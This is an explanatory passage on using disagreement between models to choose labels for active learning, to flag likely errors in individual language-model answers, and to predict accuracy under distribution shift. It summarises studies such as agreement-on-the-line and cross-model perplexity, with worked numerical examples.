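For thresholds on a line, the collection contains every threshold within r of the best one, so the region has width 2r and θ is 2. Once the learner has narrowed its options to thresholds within 1% of the best, those thresholds can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. For flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, θ grows as the square root of d.

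θ is much larger for some other problems. Hanneke shows that it is 100 when the right answer is yes only inside an unknown interval that covers 1% of the inputs. Until the learner finds a first yes, the interval could lie almost anywhere, so nearly every input stays in dispute. Finding that first yes takes on the order of 100 labels, about as many as with random sampling.

*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) quotes a bound for the case where the labels are correct and some hypothesis is perfect. The number of labels needed grows roughly as θ times d times log(1/ε), where d is again the VC dimension. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) notes that θ, measured down to an error of ε, never exceeds 1/ε. At that limit the bound is about d/ε, which is no better than random sampling.

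Noise removes most of active learning's advantage over random sampling. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof that if the best hypothesis has an error rate of ν, any active learner needs a number of labels at least proportional to (ν/ε)² to come within ε of that rate. With ν at 10%, moving from within 1 percentage point of the best to within half a point quadruples this minimum. Random sampling also needs about four times as many labels for that step, so active learning saves at best a constant factor. Hanneke proves that A² can do better if every hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best one also gives nearly the same answers.

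Requesting labels for random inputs in the disagreement region can waste labels, because an input belongs to the region even if only two of a million hypotheses disagree about its label. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) constructs a problem on which every method of this kind does poorly.

### Committees of language models

These guarantees do not carry over directly to a committee of language models, because nobody draws the models at random from those that fit the labels, and a wrong answer rarely eliminates one. Recent projects use disagreement more loosely. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to direct experts who are revising a codebook, the written instructions for labelling. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the human annotator with a mixture of language models and treats discrepancies between labels as a sign that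 the labels are unreliable. It reports performance comparable to human annotation and better than that of a single language model.

*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) addresses how to choose the best of several language models on a limited annotation budget. Disagreement is well suited to this task because labels for questions that two models answer identically cannot show which model is better. If the two models disagree on 20% of questions, 200 labels on disputed questions are as useful for comparing them as about 1,000 labels on random questions. If they disagree on 90%, the same 200 labels are equivalent to only about 222 random ones, so random sampling does almost as well.

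The choice of score also affects which examples get labeled. One of the baselines in *Which LLM to pick?* calculates how much each model's answer differs from the others on average, and selects an example for labeling only if these averages vary between models. If answers can only match or not match, the averages vary when one of four models disagrees with the rest, but not when the models split two-two, because each model then differs from exactly two others. This baseline would therefore skip the even splits that query by committee is meant to select.

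Labeling only the disputed questions can show which model is best without showing how accurate it is. Suppose labels on the disputed 20% show that model A is right on 15% of all questions and model B on the other 5%. A is 10 percentage points more accurate, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on the 80% that nobody checked. Balcan and colleagues found the same effect in A². For some sets of hypotheses, it can find a near-best one with fewer labels than are needed to measure that hypothesis's error rate with the same precision.

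### The blind spot

Choosing inputs by committee disagreement never selects those on which all members are wrong in the same way. In the threshold example, suppose the correct answer above the threshold is yes except between 0.80 and 0.85, where it is no. Once the learner has a yes label at 0.60, every remaining threshold predicts yes for all higher inputs. The learner therefore never requests a label between 0.80 and 0.85, and 5% of inputs stay wrong no matter how many labels it collects.

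Cohn and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure with a neural network, using a method that selected inputs for labeling where the network's output was uncertain. The inputs whose correct label was yes formed two separate regions, and the first random sample happened to contain no example from the right-hand one. Over ten rounds of labeling, the method concentrated on the left-hand region and ignored the other completely. A committee would also ignore the right-hand region if all its networks had learned to answer no there.

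If a person labels every question on which the models disagree and the supervisor accepts every answer on which they agree, the independent pair of 80%-accurate models described earlier produces a dataset that is 98.7% correct. The correlated pair produces one that is 92.8% correct. The remaining 7.2% are errors that both models make, so labelling disputed questions cannot remove them.

One remedy is to audit a random sample of the agreed answers. About 9% of the correlated pair's agreed answers are wrong, so an audit of 50 would find four or five errors on average and would miss them all less than 1% of the time. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong, a supervisor must label about 300 of them at random and find no errors. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate to be ruled out, so the audit gives up the logarithmic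 growth that made active learning attractive.

The supervisor can also combine the audit with the ordinary labelling by giving every input some chance of selection. For example, people might label all the disputed questions and a random 5% of the agreed ones, and count each agreed label 20 times. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy over the whole dataset, although a few heavily weighted labels can change the estimate a lot.

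Cohn and colleagues instead used a committee of two models, one that marks as many inputs positive as the existing labels allow and one that marks as few. They requested labels for inputs on which the two differ. The models therefore disagree about an unexplored region where a positive label is still possible, even if no ordinary network would have marked it positive. This is an early form of training models to disagree, and it can expose an error only if some model in the class can avoid it.

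## Flagging likely errors on single answers

Once a system is in use, disagreement can also serve as a warning about individual answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect answers to the same question from several models, or have one model score another's answer.
2. Turn the differences into a number, such as the share of the other models that disagree with the answer.
3. Choose a threshold for that number.
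4. Deliver the answers that score below the threshold, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

Ranking the answers from least to most suspect requires no labels. Choosing a threshold for flagging them is harder, because without labels nobody knows how many errors lie on either side of it. One option is to base the threshold on how many answers reviewers can check. A team that can check 200 answers a day would check the 200 most suspect each day.

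### Measuring the quality of a warning

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two of them wrong. Twenty other models answer the same questions, and the score for each of the first model's answers is the share of the other models that disagree with it.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
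| First model's answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher, more suspect score, with a tie counting as half. The two wrong answers and eight right ones make 16 pairs. The wrong answer to question 10 scores higher than all eight right answers, and the wrong answer to question 5 scores higher than four of them, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

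The AUROC covers all possible thresholds at once, but an operator has to pick one. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the risk and coverage at each threshold. Coverage is the share of answers the system delivers, starting with the least suspect, and risk is the error rate among them.

| Answers delivered | Coverage | Errors delivered | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11% |
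| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Withholding the most suspect answer nearly halves the risk. Withholding four more brings it back up to 20%, because those four are all correct and the remaining error is one that most of the other models share. The area under the curve, which is the average risk over all ten levels of coverage, is 9.5%. It would be about 20% for a random ranking and 3.1% for a perfect one.

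### Ensembles of image classifiers

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea, *deep ensembles*, in 2017. A developer trains the same neural network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time, and averages the probabilities that the networks give to each answer. Where the networks disagree, the average is spread over several answers, so the ensemble is less confident. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), five networks did much better than one in the 2017 experiments, and using more than ten added little. The main drawback is that five networks need five times as much computation and memory as one.

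Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, used an ensemble to check a separate model that was already in use. Their method works on a whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs:

1. Train several check models on the data that the deployed model learned from.
2. Flag every new input on which the majority of the check models disagree with the deployed model.
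3. Give each flagged input the majority's answer as a provisional label, and train the check models further on the original data and, with a small weight, on these labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, replacing the list of flagged inputs each time.

Some provisional labels are right, and training on them helps the check models recognise similar errors they missed in the previous round. A wrong provisional label does less harm than in ordinary training, because the flag stays in place as long as the label differs from the deployed model's answer.

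Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds most errors if three conditions hold. The check models must be right on nearly all inputs the deployed model gets right. They must keep disagreeing with it on inputs they have already flagged. On the deployed model's other errors, they must either be right or give varied answers. The third condition fails if the check models make the same mistakes as the deployed model. This condition held fairly well when the researchers trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits with coloured backgrounds. Where the check models had neither flagged an error nor learned the right answer, two of them disagreed with each other at least 27% of the time.

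Chen and colleagues scored their flags by F1, which combines the share of flags that are real errors with the share of errors that get a flag (1 is perfect). On digit images from unfamiliar sources, their better version scored 0.88, compared with 0.47 for flags based on the deployed model's own confidence. It scored 0.80 against 0.69 on wildlife camera photographs, and 0.43 against 0.42 on product reviews. A single check model from earlier work had scored 0.84 on the digits, so most of the gain there came from having a second model at all.

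In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether disagreement among an ensemble's members adds information beyond the uncertainty of the individual networks. They confirmed that members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks are also less confident on those images. When familiar and unfamiliar images had the same average uncertainty across members, the amount of disagreement was almost the same.

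Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. The two models' improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 across familiar images and 0.76 across a newly collected test set, so the larger network helped mostly on the same images as the ensemble. They conclude that an ensemble is a convenient way to get better uncertainty estimates, but that a suitable single network can match it.

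*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes ensembles as widely considered the best method in practice. The objection is also weaker for language models from different companies, because each company chooses its own data and training methods, whereas the image classifiers in an ensemble all learned from the same labelled dataset. And a supervisor checking the largest model available has no larger model to use in place of an ensemble.

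### Scoring one model's answer with another

In the method of Gorbett and Jana from the first section, the model that answers is the generator, and the model that reads its answer is the verifier, which writes nothing itself. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position they give every possible next token a probability. If the answer consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and the verifier gives token $y_t$ the probability $p_v(y_t)$ after reading the question x and the earlier tokens, the *cross-model perplexity* is

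$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

The perplexity of a one-token answer is one divided by the token's probability. For a longer answer, it is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, so the perplexity is 3.3. In one example, a Llama model gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A Qwen model assigned "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity was high.

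*Cross-model entropy* measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whichever token the generator chose:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where w runs over all possible tokens. The two scores can rank answers differently. Suppose the generator answers A to a four-option question and the verifier gives B 98% and A 2%. The perplexity is 50, but the entropy is only 0.10 because the verifier is nearly certain. If the verifier gives each option 25%, the perplexity falls to 4 and the entropy rises to 1.39. For an answer of a single token, the entropy doesn't depend on the generator's answer at all, only on the question.

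Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They paired some small generators with larger verifiers, and also paired models of similar size from different families. The MMLU averages of 0.73 and 0.59 from the first section cover 15 pairs, and cross-model perplexity beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of them. The largest gain came when Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B, where cross-model perplexity scored 0.90 and OLMo's own entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance.

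The score picks up errors that the verifier does not share. When Llama 8B checked OLMo 7B on MMLU, the average perplexity on questions that only OLMo got wrong was nine times the average for the other cases, including those where both models were wrong. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in every case.

Results were weaker on two other tests, TriviaQA and GSM8K. TriviaQA has trivia questions, which the models answered either with a supporting passage or from memory, and GSM8K has multi-step school math problems. On TriviaQA with a passage, perplexity averaged 0.66, while the generator's own entropy scored 0.73. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B, perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

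Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in the two models' knowledge, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B on the same questions, perplexity scored 0.47, but comparing the two models' written answers scored 0.85. Qwen's answers evidently contained useful information that perplexity missed. Wording may explain this, since Gorbett and Jana note that perplexity can penalise a correct answer for unexpected phrasing.

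The verifier was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair, so the experiments do not show whether a weaker model could check a stronger one. They also covered only seven small models from 2024 and 2025, none of them a frontier model at the time.

### Letting the second model answer for itself

The simplest alternative is to have the verifier answer the question independently, then flag the generator's answer if the two differ. Gorbett and Jana compared this with several other scores. One was *semantic entropy*, which takes ten answers from the generator alone, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. The table gives mean AUROC for model pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five percentage points.

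| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

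Comparing answers was the best method on three of the four tests, and it was far ahead on GSM8K. This is probably because the perplexity method has the verifier read the generator's reasoning before the final number, and after a faulty calculation, the wrong result is the natural next token. A verifier that solves the problem from scratch doesn't read that reasoning, so it isn't misled by it. Scoring only the final number didn't help the perplexity method, which fits this explanation.

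Some of that 0.90 also comes from strong verifiers. In one pair, the generator solved 37% of the problems and the verifier 90%, so comparing their answers was almost like checking against an answer key, and the AUROC was 0.99. But the method also scored 0.92 with two models of similar accuracy, OLMo 7B (84%) and Qwen 7B (90%). The verifier has to write a full solution to every problem, which Gorbett and Jana estimate takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as reading one.

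Comparing short answers is easy, but two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore measured similarity of meaning, s, which is 1 for identical answers. They took n answers $r_k$ from the model under test and n answers $r^{(i)}_j$ from each of m other models, and calculated

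$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\big(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\big).$$

The first quantity measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, and the second measures how much they differ from other models' answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, $U_{\text{self}}$ is zero. But if the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.7, so the error still raises a warning.

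The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, both measures used ten answers, two from each of the five models for $U_{\text{total}}$ and all ten from one model for $U_{\text{self}}$. On average over the five models, $U_{\text{total}}$ had the higher AUROC on every task. The difference was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Keeping the 80% of HotpotQA answers that were least suspect under $U_{\text{total}}$ gave 69.2% accuracy, compared with 66.2% under $U_{\text{self}}$.

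The paper also tests the difference $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{self}}$, which is meant to isolate the disagreement between models. Used alone, this difference had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve than $U_{\text{self}}$ on seven of the ten tasks. Subtracting $U_{\text{self}}$ discards a useful sign of error, the variation in a model's own answers. The difference is most useful when those answers hardly vary. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest $U_{\text{self}}$, the difference was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A system that consults a second model only when the first model's answers vary would miss these errors.

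The signal is weaker on tasks with many good answers, such as summarising an article. Hamidieh and colleagues found that it worked best on tasks such as translation, where the models usually gave similar answers when they were right. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its mistakes affect these results.

The researchers also tried the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude. A weaker checker may help too. For Mistral 7B, adding one model less than half its size improved on self-consistency, although larger checkers helped more.

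### When a model agrees only with itself

Many systems rely on self-consistency because it requires only one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well self-consistency predicts correctness. In a graduate course, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

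Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of samples that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and test, where 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated and 1 that they matched perfectly.

The largest model had the weakest correlation on both tests. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of these. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so withholding answers in the other 23% would have reduced its error rate by only four percentage points. Self-consistency was more useful for the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini when prompted to reason step by step. Keeping only the 59% of cases with high agreement reduced its error rate from 42% to 28%.

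Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini kept the same preferred option on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Fifty samples with the options in a fixed order can therefore agree on a letter for reasons that have little to do with the question, and drawing more samples in that order would not reveal the problem.

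Ding also tested three Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent. Its samples reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of the answers they agreed on were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, at 63% against 58%, a difference of only two answers.

In a comparison covering 46 questions, the Claude models also shared errors with GPT-4.1. Ding's estimate of chance accounts for how often each model picks each letter.

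| Claude model | Both it and GPT-4.1 wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models missed six of the questions, and Ding warns that some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make agreement look worse than it is. Ding also could not control how randomly the Claude models sampled their answers. The check makes it plausible that models from different companies share confident errors, but it is too small to show how common these errors are in stronger models. Opus 4.7 is the most capable model in any of these experiments, and this sample is the only evidence about it.

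### What a flag is worth

A supervisor can act on a disagreement between models without knowing how correlated they are. For example, in each of the two pairs of 80%-accurate models from the first section, the supervisor could flag the first model's answer whenever the second model's differs.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that get a flag | 93% | 64% |
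| Right answers that get a flag | 20% | 10% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 54% | 62% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

A flag from the correlated pair is slightly more likely to mark a real error than a flag from an independent pair, but the correlated pair leaves more errors unflagged.

The figures of 54% and 62% reflect a general rule. If two models are equally accurate, the first is wrong while the second is right as often as the reverse. On questions with one right answer, the first model is therefore wrong in at least half of all disagreements, regardless of how accurate the models are or how correlated their errors are. A disagreement also gives a reviewer two specific answers to compare, while a unanimous wrong answer gives no hint of where to look.

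Flagging answers on which two models disagree works poorly when the checker is much weaker than the model it checks. Suppose the first model is 95% accurate and the checker 70%, with independent errors on four-option questions. They disagree on 33% of questions, but the first model is wrong on only about 14% of those. A reviewer would have to investigate about seven flags to find one error, and might start to ignore them.

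Sending a flagged question to another model helps only if that model does better on the questions it receives. Ding simulated a system that passed questions to a more expensive GPT-4.1 model whenever a cheaper one's samples disagreed. The system's accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%.

An unflagged answer is harder to interpret because the supervisor doesn't know which column of the table applies. On hard questions, unflagged answers can be wrong far more often than the rate in either column. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same answer on at most 29 of Ding's 46 questions, and at least a third of those shared answers were wrong according to the answer key.

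## Predicting accuracy on new data from disagreement

Developers often want to know what share of a batch of unlabelled data a model gets right. Agreement rates among three models give this share if the models' errors are independent. Other methods drop that assumption and rely on patterns that researchers have observed in trained neural networks.

The need is greatest under *distribution shift*, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a hospital might buy a tumour detector trained on another hospital's slides. Slides like the training data are *in-distribution*, and slides from the new hospital are *out-of-distribution*. The developer usually has labels only for the in-distribution slides.

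### Networks that disagree as often as they err

In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained two networks of the same design on separate samples of data until both fitted their training labels perfectly. The networks disagreed on new inputs about as often as each one erred, and the same was true of decision trees and some other classifiers. This match was not guaranteed, since two networks that each err on 10% of new inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

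Jiang and colleagues found that the pattern nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples. They call it the *generalization disagreement equality*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained on separate data had an average error rate of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4% of the test images. Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%.

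The equality requires the networks to share more errors than they would by chance. On yes-or-no questions, two networks with 10% error rates would disagree on 18% of inputs if their errors were independent. To disagree on only 10%, they must both be wrong on 5%, so each network shares half of its errors with the other. The method works because this overlap is predictable, and it would fail if the networks shared more or fewer errors.

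### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues' theorem about calibrated ensembles, from the first section, explains the equality. Suppose, for example, that a developer trains many networks in the same way, and for each of 100 photographs, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the photographs show cats and 20 show dogs.

Two networks drawn at random disagree on such a photograph with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single random network misclassifies, on average, 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The two rates are equal because the true labels divide in the same proportions as the networks' votes.

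With more than two categories, let $q_k$ be the share of networks that choose category k, and let $p_k$ be the share of these photographs that belong to it. Then

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2, \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Calibration makes $p_k$ equal to $q_k$, so the two rates match. Averaging over all groups of inputs extends this to the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker form of calibration, which only has to hold on average over the categories, is enough.

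If only 60 of the 100 photographs show cats, the networks are overconfident. Their disagreement is still 32%, because it depends only on the votes, but their error rate is now 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates is at most the ensemble's calibration error. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

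The theorem concerns the average over all pairs of networks, while a developer may have only one pair. In the experiments, a single pair usually came close to the average, even though an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues leave this result largely unexplained.

### Checking calibration takes labels

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular. They show that an ensemble's expected disagreement is the error rate its own probabilities imply, so assuming calibration comes close to assuming that this rate is right. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which a developer could instead use to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the objection, though they think it is safe to assume calibration on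 in-distribution data.

Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, starting with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually adding more disputed ones. Calibration worsened as they added these images, both on CIFAR-10's test images and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same categories from another source. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. The estimate is therefore least well supported where the error rate is likely to be high.

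The gap between disagreement and error levelled off as calibration got worse. Something other than calibration seems to keep the two rates close, and nobody can rely on it for a new dataset without knowing what it is. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, disagreement roughly equalled error for most combinations of training and test data when the networks were pretrained on a large general image collection. But this failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

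### Agreement-on-the-line

A developer with labelled in-distribution data can measure how accuracy relates to agreement on that data instead of assuming that error equals disagreement. John Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that when many models are tested under the same distribution shift, their accuracies on the old and new data often fall close to a straight line. A developer who knows the line's slope and intercept can predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data, but fitting the line requires labels for the new data.

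Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They calculated how often pairs of networks agree on the old data and on the new data, which takes no labels. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates fell on nearly the same line, and when the accuracies were scattered, the agreement rates were too.

The lines are straight on a *probit scale*, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area below it. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%. If Φ⁻¹ is this conversion, a is the slope and b is the intercept, then

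$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b,$$

and approximately the same a and b apply to agreement rates. For a set of satellite images called fMoW, in which the new images come from later years, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. The agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect at least three networks, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled old data.
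2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert all these rates to the probit scale, and fit a line to the agreement rates.
4. Check that the agreement rates lie close to the line. If they are scattered, don't trust the prediction.
5. Put each network's old accuracy into the equation of the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the old inputs and 71% of the new ones, and another agrees on 80% and 56.3%. On the probit scale, the first pair's agreement falls from 1.28 to 0.55 and the second's from 0.84 to 0.16, so the line relating new agreement to old has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6. A network with 92% accuracy on the old data has a probit of 1.405. The same line gives a predicted probit of 0.9 × 1.405 − 0.6 = 0.665 on the new data, or an accuracy of about 75%.

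Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. Their better version, ALine-D, also takes account of whether a particular pair lies above or below the line. For networks i and j, it sets the average of their two unknown probits on the new data equal to

$$\Phi^{-1}(A^{\text{new}}_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \Phi^{-1}(p_j)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(A^{\text{old}}_{ij})\right),$$

where A is the pair's agreement rate and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the accuracies on the old data. Suppose two networks with accuracies of 92% and 90% agree on 89% of the old inputs. The line implies that they should agree on 69.3% of the new ones, but they agree on only 68%. The formula then puts their average accuracy at about 71.7%, where the line alone would give 72.9%. Every pair supplies one such equation, and the method finds the accuracies that fit all of them best.

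### How close the predictions come

Baek and colleagues tested the method on more than 20 kinds of shift, using at least 150 networks of many designs for most of them. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ALine-D and two alternatives. The confidence threshold method chooses a confidence cut-off so that the share of answers above it on the old data matches the model's accuracy on that data. The share of answers above the same cut-off on the new data is the predicted accuracy. Raw disagreement uses the disagreement rate itself as the predicted error.

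| New data | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Raw disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (new laboratory batches) | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
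| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The confidence threshold came close to ALine-D on several datasets and beat it on ImageNetV2, but it was less accurate for networks that performed badly on the new data, which are the ones a developer most needs to identify.

ALine-D did worst on the last two datasets, where the accuracies don't follow a line. On Camelyon17, networks with the same accuracy on the old hospitals differed widely on the new one. The agreement rates were just as scattered, so a developer could have seen the problem without any labels. On iWildCam, averaging the model's confidence predicted accuracy slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

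A developer with only one network can predict its accuracy from the disagreement among copies saved during training. These predictions had an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. They are less accurate than predictions from separately trained networks, but take much less compute.

### A straight line can still be the wrong one

The check in step 4 tests whether the agreement rates form a line, but not whether the accuracies follow the same line. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates fell almost perfectly on a line, so the developer would have seen nothing wrong, but the slope was 0.839 for the agreement rates and 0.768 for the accuracies. Of the six well-behaved shifts, this one had the largest prediction error and was the only one where the difference in slopes was statistically significant.

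Shared errors can do more damage. Suppose that in the earlier example a new kind of image makes up 10% of the new data, every network gives the same wrong answer to it, and the networks behave as before on the rest. The pair that agreed on 71% of the new inputs now agrees on 0.9 × 71 + 10 = 73.9%, and the other pair's rate rises from 56.3% to 60.7%. The new line predicts 77% accuracy for the network with 92% on the old data, but that network's true accuracy has fallen from 75% to 67%. Additional pairs would still fall close to a straight line, so the check would not reveal the error.

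### Fine-tuned foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to a task, often with a short second round of training called fine-tuning. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model start out almost identical and may keep the same errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make them differ: giving each a random final layer, showing each the training examples in a different order, or training each on a different 10% of the examples.

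Only the random final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With different orders or different subsets, the copies agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the method overestimated their accuracy. For the image model CLIP on artificially corrupted photographs, the average prediction error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37.0% with different orders and 35.9% with different subsets. The differences were smaller for language models, where fine-tuning changed the whole model. On questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, respectively.

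Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for networks trained from scratch. Training the networks on separate data brought disagreement closest to the error rate, while giving them different starting weights made them agree slightly too often. So a developer cannot assume that a method for producing varied models under one kind of training will work under another.

Mixing different foundation models also worked for language. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama models all lay on one accuracy line, and agreement between them followed the same line. This is less likely to work for image models, because earlier research found that image models pretrained on different data can follow different accuracy lines. The paper suggests that the language models may have behaved alike because their training text was similar.

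The method did not give reliable predictions for models used without fine-tuning, which is how most people now use language models. The largest models in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were classification and short question answering. The study's main comparison with other methods also leaves out the shifts where agreement did not form a clear line.

### Artificial and natural shifts

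Many earlier tests used photographs with artificial fog, snow or other corruptions, which are easy to produce in large numbers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten prediction methods, including agreement-on-the-line, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It included shifts that earlier studies had rarely covered, such as changes in a picture's background, the camera position or the people shown.

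Most of the methods ranked performance well under artificial corruptions but generally failed to do so under natural shifts. This failure is more serious than predicting accuracies that are off by a few percentage points, because those predictions could still help a developer choose between models if the ranking were good.

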